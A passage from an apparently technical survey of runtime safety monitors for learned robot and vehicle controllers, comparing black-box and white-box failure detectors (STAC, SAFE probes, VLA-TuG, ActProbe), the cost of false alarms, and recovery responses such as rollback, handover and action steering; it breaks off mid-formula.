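### What the proofs assume

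The guarantee requires that the model of the system be accurate, or that its errors stay within the limits the proof allows. In the braking example, with a half-second decision period, the check permits the car to accelerate when it is 17.35 metres from the wall. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver 3.5 metres per second squared instead of 5, the car then hits the wall at about 6 metres per second. Similarly, Jäger and colleagues found that predicting one step ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, but a more realistic simulation required a longer prediction. An earlier alarm from a white-box monitor could add some margin against such errors, though without a guarantee.

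The proof also depends on accurate knowledge of the current state. The rover's guarantee assumes that no obstacle sticks out by more than a centimetre between two neighbouring sensor beams. A bad reading can make the fallback dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues note that a navigation fault must not cause the F-16's collision-avoidance system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore does not intervene when it detects a failure in a part it relies on, which leaves the aircraft without its protection.

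Decisions must arrive on time. If the car's decision module misses one half-second deadline while the car accelerates, a full second passes between checks, and the car needs 25.4 metres instead of 17.35. Black-Box Simplex protects against late checks by storing a plan, but the component that carries out the plan must still run on time.

Finally, the fallback must perform as described in the proof. In the path-tracking simulations that the 12.45-second wait is based on, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path when the fallback started inside its recoverable set. In later tests with a poorly trained learned controller, the robot strayed up to 0.936 metres, because the square corners were sharper than anything in those simulations. It stayed within the 1-metre limit only because that limit left a margin above the simulated maximum.

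## White-box and black-box monitors compared

A Simplex system already checks the state and the proposed actions, so a white-box monitor is worth adding only if it warns better than a black-box monitor, which does not use the controller's internals. The RADICS traffic test could not show whether it does, because neither of its monitors read the network's internals. Studies of robot arms have since compared the two kinds directly, but their rankings depend a good deal on who ran the comparison.

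### Extrapolating the observed motion

Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, assume that nobody knows how the system or its controller works. Their monitor sees only the state at regular intervals. It extends the recent motion with a Taylor polynomial, which for degree 2 is

*x*(*t* + *s*) ≈ *x*₀ + *vs* + *as*²/2,

and estimates the velocity *v* and acceleration *a* from the last three observations, taken *τ* seconds apart:

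*v* = (*x*₀ − *x*₋₁)/*τ* and *a* = (*x*₀ − 2*x*₋₁ + *x*₋₂)/*τ*².

Suppose a racing car must stay at least 0.5 metres from the edge of the track, and its last three distances, measured a tenth of a second apart, were 2.00, 1.90 and 1.77 metres. It is approaching the edge at 1.3 metres per second, and that speed is increasing by 3 metres per second every second. The car would cross the limit in 0.98 seconds at constant speed, or in 0.58 seconds if the acceleration is included.

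Driving systems widely use the constant-speed forecast, which is known as time to collision. Henzinger and colleagues compared it with their own monitor on simulated racing cars. Of the 70 controllers they tested, 54 followed a planned path and 16 steered towards the largest gap. The table gives the share of steps before a violation that had a warning, and the share of other steps that had a false warning.

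| Controllers and horizon | Taylor: correct warnings | Taylor: false warnings | Time to collision: correct warnings | Time to collision: false warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path, 0.5 s | 99.9% | 1.4% | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| Largest gap, 0.5 s | 99.3% | 5.4% | 80.8% | 1.8% |
| Planned path, 1 s | 99.1% | 9.9% | 87.0% | 23.6% |
| Largest gap, 1 s | 99.7% | 26.2% | 91.1% | 19.8% |

At one second, only about half of the Taylor monitor's warnings for the path-following cars were correct, and about a third of those for the gap-seeking cars, which moved less smoothly. (A second test, on a simulated F-16, also favoured the Taylor monitor, but its published counts contradict one another.)

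The method comes with an error bound. For a polynomial of degree *l* and a forecast *s* seconds ahead, the error is at most

*B* *s*^(l+1) / (*l* + 1)!

plus terms that shrink with *τ*. *B* is the largest value that the next higher derivative of the motion reaches during the forecast. For degree 2 that derivative is the rate of change of the acceleration, and doubling the horizon multiplies this part of the bound by eight.

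The bound requires smooth motion and a known *B*, and a learned controller guarantees neither. Many networks use activation functions with a sharp corner, which breaks the smoothness condition, and a policy that suddenly changes its plan can jerk harder than in any recorded motion. All 70 racing controllers were hand-designed, so the results do not show how well the method works on neural networks.

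Sensor noise may be a bigger problem. With observations 0.01 seconds apart, as in the racing test, a degree-2 forecast half a second ahead multiplies the last three readings by 1,301, −2,550 and 1,250, so independent errors of 1 millimetre per reading would typically move the forecast by about 3 metres. Fitting the curve to more readings would reduce this error, but Henzinger and colleagues leave that to future work.

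### Forecasting the safety measure

Sharifi and colleagues also predict the system's future, but they train a network to do it. For the taxiing aircraft, this network receives recent values of the safety measure *y*, recent outputs of the vision network, and conditions such as cloud cover and the angle of the sun. It predicts a probability distribution for *y* at each future step, and the monitor acts on the unfavourable end. For example, if the median forecast keeps the aircraft a metre inside the limit but the worst 5% of the distribution lies beyond it, a monitor set to the 5% level raises an alarm.

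They argue for this design because most monitors of learned components try to detect wrong outputs, but a wrong output need not endanger the system, as when the car takes a carriage for a truck. A confidence or novelty monitor that raised an alarm there would correctly detect a problem with the network but hand control to the fallback unnecessarily. The forecaster can learn that a 2-metre error in the estimated position matters near the edge of the safe strip but hardly matters in the middle.

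This objection is strong against uncertainty and novelty scores. It is weaker against a probe trained on the outcomes of whole runs, because such a probe can learn to ignore errors that don't affect the outcome. However, most probes learn from task failures rather than from the safety violations that the monitor needs to predict. A forecaster of *y* can also warn of danger that the controller did not cause, such as another vehicle cutting in.

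Sharifi and colleagues tested four network designs, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted imminent violations most accurately. The experiments took more than 7,500 GPU hours, but the trained forecasters run quickly. The approach also needs a safety measure that sensors can supply during operation. Satellite positioning gives an aircraft's distance from the centreline, but no sensor gives a single number for how close a kitchen robot is to spoiling its work.

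### Comparing successive plans

Robot arms offer another outside signal. Their policies replan before they finish a chunk of actions, so the unused end of the old plan covers the same moments as the start of the new one. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built STAC on the idea that a policy in familiar conditions sticks to its plans. STAC draws a batch of plans at each planning step, measures a statistical distance *D* between the old and new batches where they overlap, and adds up the distances:

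*η* = Σᵢ *D*(old planᵢ, new planᵢ₊₁).

STAC compares batches of plans, which avoids a false alarm when there are two good routes. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, both before and after replanning, the two batches match even though a single plan from each may differ completely. STAC needs no examples of failure, and a threshold set on successful runs bounds its false alarms.

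In one simulated test, two mobile robots had to close a box whose size differed from those in training. STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised an alarm in 7% of the successful runs. Three scores that measured how unfamiliar the images looked, one computed with the policy's own image encoder, raised an alarm in every successful run. The policy could handle many of the new boxes, but the novelty scores could not distinguish these from the boxes it would fail to close.

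STAC does badly when the policy is wrong but consistent, such as when it confidently puts an object in the wrong place. It caught 44% of failures in tests made up mainly of this kind. Agia and colleagues therefore combined it with a general vision-language model that checks the video for lack of progress. The combined system, Sentinel, caught 93% of the failures in these tests, but its false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. GPT-4o, the model they used in most tests, took 14 seconds on average to answer. They consider this delay acceptable because a robot that is merely stuck is seldom an emergency.

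STAC is only partly a black-box monitor because it has to query the policy repeatedly. ActProbe uses only the plans that the policy already sends to the robot. It measures the squared difference between overlapping plans and the overall size of the current plan, much like the automatic labels in FailureSpot. A recurrent network with about 24,000 parameters turns these signals into a failure score. According to *ActProbe*, a probe on hidden activations overfits to the tasks it has seen because activations mix the look of the scene with the policy's behaviour, while actions contain only the behaviour.

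ActProbe's network also receives the elapsed time and an encoding of the written instruction. In a test with GR00T on five categories of household task, ActProbe averaged an AUROC of 0.77 with the instruction and 0.67 without it, compared with 0.66 for SAFE's simpler probe. Most of ActProbe's lead in this test therefore came from the instruction rather than the actions. For tasks with a coffee machine, replacing the instruction with one from an unrelated category lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.40.

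### SAFE's table

*SAFE* compares far more methods than most evaluations do. The team that built the SAFE probes also tested every competing method, using the team's own recordings of OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 on LIBERO-10, and of a reproduction of π0 in SimplerEnv, a set of simulated copies of real-robot tests. The table gives the average AUROC on unseen tasks over three random splits. Token uncertainty is a score based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own output.

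| Score | What it needs | Settings in the average | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simpler probe | activations | 4 | 0.780 |
| SAFE, recurrent probe | activations | 4 | 0.770 |
| Best distance score | activations | 4 | 0.739 |
| STAC with one plan per step | actions | 3 | 0.737 |
| Best variance over 10 samples | repeated queries | 4 | 0.708 |
| STAC with 10 plans per step | repeated queries | 3 | 0.651 |
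| Token uncertainty, four versions | output probabilities | 2 | 0.543–0.616 |

The averages cover different settings because some scores do not apply to every model. STAC, for example, cannot score OpenVLA, which has no overlapping plans. On the three settings shared by the probes and single-plan STAC, the probes average 0.786 and 0.795, and their lead widens to about 5 or 6 points.

Most of that lead comes from SimplerEnv, where each split tested the probes on a single unseen task per robot. The probes average 0.778 and 0.769 over the two shared LIBERO settings, and single-plan STAC averages 0.753. Full STAC had the best score for π0-FAST in LIBERO, at 0.853, but did slightly worse than chance for π0. It ran with 10 plans per step instead of the original 256 because large VLAs are slow to sample.

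These figures support a modest advantage for reading the activations, but they ignore when the warnings came.

### VLA-TuG's table

Podolinsky and colleagues did measure earliness. They re-implemented eight rival monitors, gave them the same recordings as VLA-TuG, and chose each one's settings on validation runs without looking at the unseen tasks. Their score is the same early-detection area that they used to compare labelling schemes, on which random alarms would get 20 out of 100. Part of the results:

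| Monitor | LIBERO-10, π0.5: seen | Unseen | LIBERO-X, new tasks: seen | Unseen | LIBERO-X, new skills: seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 75.1 | 47.9 | 67.9 | 40.2 | 67.8 | 39.0 |
| SAFE, recurrent | 75.5 | 34.9 | 64.6 | 40.4 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| SAFE, simpler | 74.1 | 39.9 | 59.3 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 23.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 85.7 | 40.2 | 69.6 | 30.6 | 71.2 | 15.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.1 | 24.2 | 70.5 | 28.5 | 68.5 | 19.0 |
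| STAC | 33.8 | 36.4 | 21.0 | 28.0 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| ActProbe | 39.3 | 26.7 | 12.6 | 22.7 | 20.3 | 13.6 |

The distance scores performed best on seen tasks in all three settings, but their performance dropped sharply on unseen tasks. They compare each step with stored steps from both successful and failed runs, which works well when the same scenes recur. On new skills, the Mahalanobis distance did worse than random alarms.

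STAC's score barely changes between seen and unseen tasks because STAC isn't trained on the recordings and so can't overfit to them. With π0.5 on LIBERO-10, it scored 36.4 on unseen tasks, above the 34.9 of SAFE's recurrent probe. That lead means little because both scores vary by 3 to 5 points from split to split. The simpler SAFE probe and VLA-TuG both scored higher than STAC.

The action monitors probably did poorly on LIBERO-X because the robot went for the wrong object in more than a third of the failures. An arm that moves smoothly towards the wrong cup produces consistent plans of ordinary size, and a monitor without the camera image cannot distinguish the cups. None of π0.5's failures on LIBERO-10 were of this kind, and STAC had its best result there. But GR00T also rarely chose the wrong object on LIBERO-10, and STAC scored only 17.5 on its unseen tasks, so wrong-object failures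 cannot be the whole explanation.

### When the ranking reverses

ActProbe is close to useless in that table but ranks first overall in its own paper's results. *ActProbe* reports tests with four VLAs on LIBERO-10 and RoboCasa, a household benchmark, with 50 training runs per task. The method outscored both SAFE probes on all four sets of unseen tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.738 compared with 0.648 for SAFE's simpler probe. On seen tasks, the SAFE probes won two of the five comparisons.

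Different measures may account for some of the reversal. ActProbe's evaluation uses the highest score in the first quarter of each run and does not use failure onsets. If the quarter refers to each run's own length, as the description suggests, failed runs are scored over more steps. For example, the first quarter is about 62 steps for a successful run that ends after 250 steps, but 125 for a failed run that reaches a 500-step limit. This favours scores that tend to rise with elapsed time. Both ActProbe's score and SAFE's summed score could do so, so it is unclear which monitor gained more.

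ActProbe also did best in a small test on a humanoid robot, but its accuracy was too low to reassure an operator. After training only in simulation, it classified 11 of 24 runs correctly, when random guessing would get about 12. SAFE's simpler probe got 5 right, and single-plan STAC got 1.

In all three evaluations, the team's own monitor performed best overall. Even when a team tries to be fair, it knows how to tune its own method and tends to choose tasks and measures that suit the problem it set out to solve. A comparison run by people with no monitor of their own would be stronger evidence. So far, access to the activations seems to help most when the robot misreads the scene but still moves smoothly, and there is little evidence of a general advantage.

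### Lead time, running cost and updates

Neither SAFE's AUROC table nor VLA-TuG's early-detection table gives lead times in seconds. The racing monitor was useful up to between half a second and a second ahead; beyond that, nearly half or more of its warnings were wrong. Sentinel does not aim to warn before a failure. In principle, a probe could warn earliest, because the policy has to select the wrong cup before the arm moves towards it. VLA-TuG's results on LIBERO-X are consistent with this but do not isolate the moment of selection.

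The monitors also differ in what they require:

| Monitor | Access | Computing time per step | After a controller update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation of states | measured state | up to about 2 ms | no change |
| Forecast of the safety measure | state, conditions, component outputs | low | probably new training |
| STAC | repeated queries | 21 ms, including sampling | new threshold |
| ActProbe | actions and instruction | 0.15–3 ms | new threshold, perhaps new training |
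| VLA-TuG | activations | 0.12 ms | new training and threshold |

The probe adds little computing time. VLA-TuG adds about 0.2% to GR00T's planning time, which Podolinsky and colleagues measured at 54 milliseconds per call. Some white-box scores need much more memory and time. The nearest-neighbour score had to store 3 gigabytes of activations and took 369 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor, nearly as long as the 400 milliseconds between plans.

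Updates are the larger burden, because a probe may stop working when engineers retrain the policy. Refitting VLA-TuG takes only 6.8 seconds on one graphics card, but the new policy must first produce new runs. *SAFE* used 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 real-robot tasks. If each run took a minute, collecting 780 new runs would take 13 hours of robot time, and longer if the new policy rarely failed.

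An action-based monitor can partly transfer between controllers. An ActProbe network trained on GR00T's runs and applied to π0.5 without retraining had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.70 across six task categories. That is better than chance but hardly good enough to use. The threshold would need recalibrating in any case, because a new policy may replan more or less smoothly than the original even when it succeeds.

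### Faults that mislead the controller and the monitor

A probe has access only to what the controller has encoded. Suppose glare hides a glass on a table, so the controller's activations represent the table as empty. The arm sweeps across the table, and the probe gives no warning because it reads the same activations. Someone could also alter the image deliberately, so that a single change both pushes the controller into a bad action and keeps the monitor's score low. A good record on accidental faults would not rule this out.

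The results for control tasks bear on this only indirectly. In the LIBERO-10 runs of Podolinsky and colleagues, half of which had a partly blocked camera view, VLA-TuG's early warnings on unseen tasks were still well above the random level. So a probe can still work under a disturbance that makes the controller fail, and it may detect a trace of the disturbance itself. But those obstructions were not chosen to deceive the monitor. In the box-closing test, the shared encoding caused false alarms rather than missed failures, because the new box sizes disrupted the score based on the policy's encoder in every run, including those in which the policy succeeded.

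A black-box monitor can still be affected by the same errors as the controller. STAC and ActProbe judge a policy by its actions, so they may miss a failure when the policy misreads the scene with high confidence and therefore acts consistently. Sentinel's video model is a separate network, but it also relies on camera images, so glare could affect both it and the policy. The runway forecaster is arguably more independent. The vision network estimates the aircraft's position from images, but the safety measure comes from satellite positioning, so a camera fault would not affect that measurement.

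A separate sensor therefore protects against bad inputs better than a separate network on the same sensor. The separate sensor gives no early warning by itself, because the aircraft must begin to drift before its measured position changes. This is a reason to use an outside monitor and a probe together, though the benefit depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

### Combining two monitors

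Suppose monitor A catches 60% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successful runs, and monitor B catches 90% with false alarms in 2%. The system can act when either raises an alarm or only when both do. If their alarms are independent within failed runs and within successful runs, the results are

either: 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 96% of failures, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 = 11.8% false alarms;

both: 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of failures, and 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% false alarms.

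Monitors that watch the same robot are seldom independent. For two alarms with probabilities *p* and *q* and a correlation of *ρ*,

P(both) = *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)) and P(either) = *p* + *q* − P(both).

The next table uses a correlation of 0.3 and then the extreme case, in which one monitor raises an alarm only when the other does too. The last two columns apply the rates to 1,000 runs with 50 failures.

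| Rule and overlap | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Caught out of 50 | False alarms in 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 90% | 2% | 45 | 19 |
| Either, independent | 96% | 11.8% | 48 | 112 |
| Either, correlation 0.3 | 91.6% | 10.5% | 46 | 100 |
| Either, full overlap | 90% | 10% | 45 | 95 |
| Both, independent | 54% | 0.2% | 27 | 2 |
| Both, correlation 0.3 | 58.4% | 1.5% | 29 | 14 |
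| Both, full overlap | 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 |

Even with independent alarms, the "either" rule detects three more failures than B alone but raises 93 more false alarms. Lowering B's threshold might catch those three with fewer added false alarms. If the alarms overlap fully, B alone detects at least as many failures as each rule and raises no more false alarms. Correlation reduces the benefit of each rule because the second monitor adds fewer new detections under "either" and removes fewer false alarms under "both".

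Published data on how far different monitors catch the same failures are hard to interpret. In a test with π0.5, ActProbe caught most of the failures that SAFE's simpler probe caught, which suggests that adding that probe to ActProbe would have gained little. Sentinel's result is more encouraging, but it rests on ten failures, too few to show that STAC and the video model complement each other. On a real robot that had to push a chair, STAC caught 8 of the 10 failures, the video model caught 9, and together they caught all 10. If the video model's one miss had fallen at random among the ten, there was an 80% chance that it would be a failure STAC had caught.

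The rules also affect timing. An "either" rule acts on the first alarm, while a "both" rule waits for the second, which is one reason FIPER's double condition delayed its warnings. In a Simplex system, a white-box monitor may add alarms to those from the recoverability check but may not overrule it, so engineers can combine the two only with "either". They can still use "both" for monitors that raise only the optional early alarms.

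## Recovering performance after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the response leaves the system better off than carrying on would have. In a Simplex system, a fallback controller takes over. In the RADICS traffic test, the fallback was a timer, and it recovered about two-thirds of the lost speed. Robot arms seldom have a simple fallback that can finish the task, so researchers have tried other responses. These differ in what they require and in how much harm they do when the alarm is false.

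| Response | What it needs | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and reset | a way to restore the scene | a reset and another attempt |
| Hand over control | a second controller or a person | a slower run, or the person's time |
| Return to an earlier state | a way to undo recent steps | the repeated steps |
| Short correction | a reference for what the robot should be doing | a few steps |
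| Steer the actions or activations | a direction that improves them | a slightly different action, perhaps a worse one |
| Retrain the controller | recorded violations and time offline | little during the run |

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, count the good and the harm of an intervention separately. Suppose a controller succeeds in a share *b* of its runs. With the monitor and its response added, a share *r* of those successes survive and a share *s* of the failures become successes. The new success rate is *br* + (1 − *b*)*s*, which is at least as high as the old one if

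*b*(1 − *r*) ≤ (1 − *b*)*s*.

In their system, a general vision-language model watches the robot's cameras, rewords the instruction when the VLA stalls, and briefly takes over the arm if that fails. The trigger is black-box because it relies on camera images. The VLA alone succeeded in 115 of 200 simulated household scenes. With the system, 104 of those scenes still succeeded, as did 37 of the 85 that had failed, which raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. At the same rescue rate, the system would have lowered the overall success rate only if it had lost more than 32% of the VLA's successes. For a VLA that already succeeded 95% of the time, that limit would be about 2%.

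### Restarting failed runs from saved states

A recording of a failed run doesn't show whether another response would have saved it. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulation. It saves the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps, then restores each saved state and tries different responses from it. Of its 1,562 runs with OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO tasks, 262 failed. It restarted from saved states 128,340 times.

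They tried two responses. In one, the policy simply continues. In the other, a fixed script freezes the arm, puts down whatever the gripper may be holding, pulls the arm back and returns control to the policy. The script takes 20 or 30 steps, and every restart must finish within the original limit of 220 steps. A saved state *s* counts as recoverable if

max_*a* P(success | *s*, *a*) ≥ 0.5,

where *a* ranges over the responses allowed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues estimate this probability cautiously, so a state with 16 restarts needs at least 10 successes. The table shows how many failed runs contained at least one recoverable state.

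| Policy and conditions | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT weakened by noise of 0.2 | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT weakened by noise of 0.3 | 87 | 51 | 41 |

With either response allowed, 34 of the 66 failures in the first row had a recoverable state. The script made things worse for the weakened policies, perhaps because it used up time and put down objects the robot was holding properly. So whether a state is recoverable depends on which responses are available to the system.

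The figure of 14 also depends on noise that the researchers added to the arm's commands after each restart. Without this noise, OpenVLA-OFT repeats its earlier actions exactly and fails again. In 61 failures that they could replay without noise, continuing never worked, but the script still produced a recoverable state in 31. The noise therefore does not explain the script's benefit in the first row.

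The chance to recover often passed early. In the 14 runs that were recoverable by continuing, the last recoverable state came at a median of step 44, typically 7 steps after the first attempt to grasp. When the robot later dropped an object, it typically did so 34 steps after the last recoverable state. An alarm at the moment of the drop would count as early under Podolinsky and colleagues' definition of failure onset, but by then the policy could no longer recover by continuing.

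### The break-even false-alarm rate

Stopping a failing run early saves the time the robot would have wasted, but stopping a run that would have succeeded requires a reset and another attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues express both the saving and the loss in units of one reset and assume that the robot retries until it completes the task.

Let *c* be the cost of one step, *L* the average length of a run and *p* the share of runs that fail. If nobody intervenes, the expected cost of completing a task, *C*, satisfies

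*C* = *cL* + *p*(1 + *C*),

because every attempt takes time and every failure adds a reset and a fresh start.

A monitor raises an alarm in a share *d* of failing runs, on average at step *t*_d instead of the time limit *T*_f. Each of these alarms saves *c*(*T*_f − *t*_d). A false alarm at step *t*_fa interrupts a run that would have finished at step *T*_s, so it costs

1 + *c*(*t*_fa − *T*_s) + *C*.

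If *f* is the false-alarm rate, the monitor breaks even when

*pdc*(*T*_f − *t*_d) = (1 − *p*) *f* [1 + *c*(*t*_fa − *T*_s) + *C*].

Solving for *f* gives the break-even rate:

*f*\* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × *dc*(*T*_f − *t*_d) / [1 + *c*(*t*_fa − *T*_s) + *C*].

The paper calculates this for a simple black-box monitor that counts the steps since the arm last moved more than a centimetre. Engineers had set its threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate. A successful run of median length counts as 0.1 resets, which determines *c*.

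| Value on LIBERO-Plus | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that fail, *p* | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| Share of failures with an alarm, *d* | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Time limit, *T*_f | 220 | 220 |
| Average alarm step in failures, *t*_d | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| Average alarm step in successes, *t*_fa | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| Natural length of the interrupted successes, *T*_s | 116.0 | 128.9 |
| Cost per step, *c* | 0.1/97 | 0.1/112 |
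| Cost without intervention, *C* | 0.297 | 0.255 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate, *f*\* | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

For OpenVLA-OFT the calculation is

*f*\* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / (0.944 + 0.297) = 1.01%.

An alarm in a failing run saves 87 steps, worth about 0.09 resets, while a false alarm wastes about 1.24 resets. It therefore takes about 14 correct alarms to make up for one false one. Over 1,000 attempts, the monitor would save about 11 resets' worth of time and waste about 78. This adds an average of 0.0835 resets per completed task, an increase of 28%.

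Even a detector that detected every failure at the first step could not tolerate many more false alarms. Each correct alarm would save all 220 steps, worth 0.23 resets, but the highest tolerable false-alarm rate would still be only 2.8–3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% with π0.5, depending on when the false alarms came. The conclusion doesn't depend much on how time is valued. Even when a typical successful run counts as half a reset, the step-counting monitor loses 0.055 resets per completed task.

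### How the hidden-state monitors fared

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also trained SAFE-style white-box probes on OpenVLA-OFT's hidden activations. Both the simpler and the recurrent version passed all five of the usual tests of ranking and timing in all three conditions. But the results did not show that either version was better than never intervening, or even better than random alarms at the same rate, in any condition.

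The main problem was the alarm threshold. On LIBERO-Plus, the engineers set it for 5% false alarms, but on held-out tasks the simpler probe raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs. When the response to an alarm was to stop and reset, this probe added 0.50 resets per completed task, six times as many as the step counter added. The comparison puts the probes at a disadvantage because they were tested on unfamiliar tasks and the step counter on new runs of familiar ones, although a robot in use will also encounter unfamiliar tasks.

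A monitor is more worthwhile when failures are frequent, because the break-even rate grows with *p*/(1 − *p*). With the weakened policies, the probes did better than never intervening in three of six held-out evaluations. The largest improvement was 0.043 resets, in a condition where 34% of runs failed. However, when the researchers measured uncertainty by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs, no real monitor clearly did better than never intervening in any condition.

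Switching to a lower-cost response helped more than improving the threshold. Responding to the same alarms with the recovery script instead of a reset cut the added cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still showed no clear gain over never intervening. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm on the held-out runs.

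All 262 failures in these tests ended at the time limit, so a run's length reveals its outcome, as in SAFE's LIBERO runs. This inflates the usual measures. Restricting the step-counting monitor to the early part of each run lowered its AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637.

### If a failure does harm

This cost model suits a simulator, where nothing breaks and a failed attempt wastes only some time and requires a reset, so an early alarm saves little. If the robot can spill acid or hit someone, preventing the failure matters far more than the wasted steps.

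The formula can be extended to cover this. Suppose each failure does harm worth *H* resets, and a share *e* of the alarms in failing runs come in time to prevent it. The break-even rate becomes

*f*\* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × *d*[*c*(*T*_f − *t*_d) + *eH*] / [1 + *c*(*t*_fa − *T*_s) + *C* + *pH*/(1 − *p*)].

With the OpenVLA-OFT values, the step-counting monitor would be worth using if every alarm came in time and the harm were at least as bad as about 0.6 resets. If only one in ten did, the harm would have to be at least as bad as about 32 resets.

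The last term in the denominator accounts for the harm that may occur when a false alarm leads to another attempt. For very large *H*, the break-even rate approaches *de*, the share of harmful failures that the monitor prevents. A monitor that prevents 5% of injuries and interrupts 7% of successful runs would therefore increase the number of injuries per completed task, however bad each injury is. This assumes that the robot tries again after every alarm. If a person finishes the job instead, both the calculation and the consequences of an alarm change.

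### Handing over and going back

A second controller may be able to finish a task after the first has failed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues mention AEGIS (2026), a system that hands control to a stronger policy only when needed. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that another policy can help. They collected 2,000 states in which a simulated robot had gone off course. They replay the recorded actions to reach the same state each time, then let a policy of their choice continue.

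On RoboTwin, a set of tasks for two-armed robots, each of four policies recovered from 15–20% of the states that its own mistakes had produced, while the best alternative policy recovered from 58–70%. This gap overstates the benefit of switching policies, because the researchers picked states where the original policy had failed, kept only those that some policy could solve, and identified the best alternative after seeing the results. But most of the other policies also recovered from at least 32%.

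Success rates from the normal start are a poor guide to which policy should take over. On LIBERO, a policy called UnifoLM completed 98.8% of tasks from the normal start but only 48.0% from the off-course states, while π0.5 completed 94.2% and 64.4%, respectively.

Li and colleagues also tested two responses with π0.5. One goes back 30 steps and tries again. The other gives control of the robot for 30 steps to a second network trained on other policies' successful recoveries. Each response started either immediately or when a monitor raised an alarm.

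| Procedure from the off-course state | Success |
|---|---|
| π0.5 continues | 64.4% |
| Go back 30 steps at once | 74.0% |
| Go back 30 steps at the monitor's first alarm | 77.0% |
| Correct for 30 steps at once | 71.2% |
| Correct for 30 steps at the monitor's first alarm | 75.5% |

The monitor is black-box because it is a vision-language model that classifies camera images. Waiting for an alarm probably helped because π0.5 could finish many of these runs on its own, and responding immediately disturbed some of them. The 3-point gain from waiting before going back is small for 200 test states with five attempts each.

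Returning to an earlier state is easier in simulation than on a real robot because the simulator restores the objects as well as the arm. A real robot can retrace its movements, but this doesn't undo changes to objects, such as rice spilled from a bowl.

### Short corrections

*RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes a single action. At each planning step, it draws two action plans from the policy with different random noise. If, twice in a row, the two plans disagree more than 95% of pairs did on the training data, it looks up the most similar image in successful demonstrations of the same task. It then moves the arm one step towards the position recorded there, with a small adjustment for differences between the two scenes, and returns control to the policy. The trigger requires repeated queries to the policy but no access to its activations, so it falls between black-box and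 white-box.

The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Plus, overall and for the runs in which the arm started in an unusual position.

| Policy | All runs, alone | All runs, with RESETTLE | Unusual start, alone | Unusual start, with RESETTLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 49.3% | 58.0% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| π0.5 | 70.0% | 73.7% | 63.6% | 81.4% |
| QwenPI | 80.2% | 84.6% | 61.0% | 82.4% |

Moving the arm towards a demonstrated position directly undoes an unusual starting position, which probably explains the large gains in that case. With π0.5, performance improved by no more than 3.1 points under any other kind of disturbance. On a real arm, RESETTLE added one to three successes in 20 attempts on each of three tasks, with both policies tested.

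With QwenPI, the trigger fired in 78–100% of failed runs and in 9–43% of successful ones, depending on the disturbance. So many false alarms would severely hurt performance if each one stopped and reset the run. Here a false alarm affects only one action and adds about 84 milliseconds of computing, and overall success still rose. Like STAC, the trigger misses failures in which the policy is consistently wrong.

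*CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines alarms with a policy that has learned to correct itself. It records 100 preliminary runs, measures how far off the gripper or object was in the failures, and generates new failure states with similar errors. It then adds demonstrations of recovery from these states to the VLA's training data. During a run, a black-box monitor uses camera images and estimated depth to check the positions of the gripper, the object and its target. If it finds an error, it instructs the VLA to adjust its movement or repeat the current stage.

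On seven two-armed tasks in simulation, average success rose from 39.6% to 60.7% for π0 and from 17.4% to 33.1% for π0-FAST. On a real two-armed robot, π0 went from 30.8% to 50.0%. A further test with π0 on five simulated tasks separated the two parts:

| Version of π0 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% |
| Monitor and corrective instructions only | 35.8% |
| Training on corrections only | 40.8% |
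| Both | 54.8% |

The monitor added 4 points for a policy that had never been trained on corrections and 14 for one that had. This approach requires extra training data, 50 demonstrations per type of error in simulation and 20 on the real robot. A change of task may require new demonstrations.

### Steering the actions

Steering changes what the controller does while it stays in charge. TAIL-Safe, by Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, adjusts the proposed action. It scores whether the object is in view, whether the scene looks familiar, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. A small network combines these into a score *h*, which is positive when the task still looks achievable. A second network learns the lowest score to expect from here on:

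*Q*(*s*, *a*) = min[*h*(*s*, *a*), *γQ*(*s*′, *π*(*s*′))].

If *Q* is negative, TAIL-Safe repeatedly moves the action a small distance in the direction that raises *Q* fastest,

*a* ← *a* + 0.05 ∇*Q*/‖∇*Q*‖,

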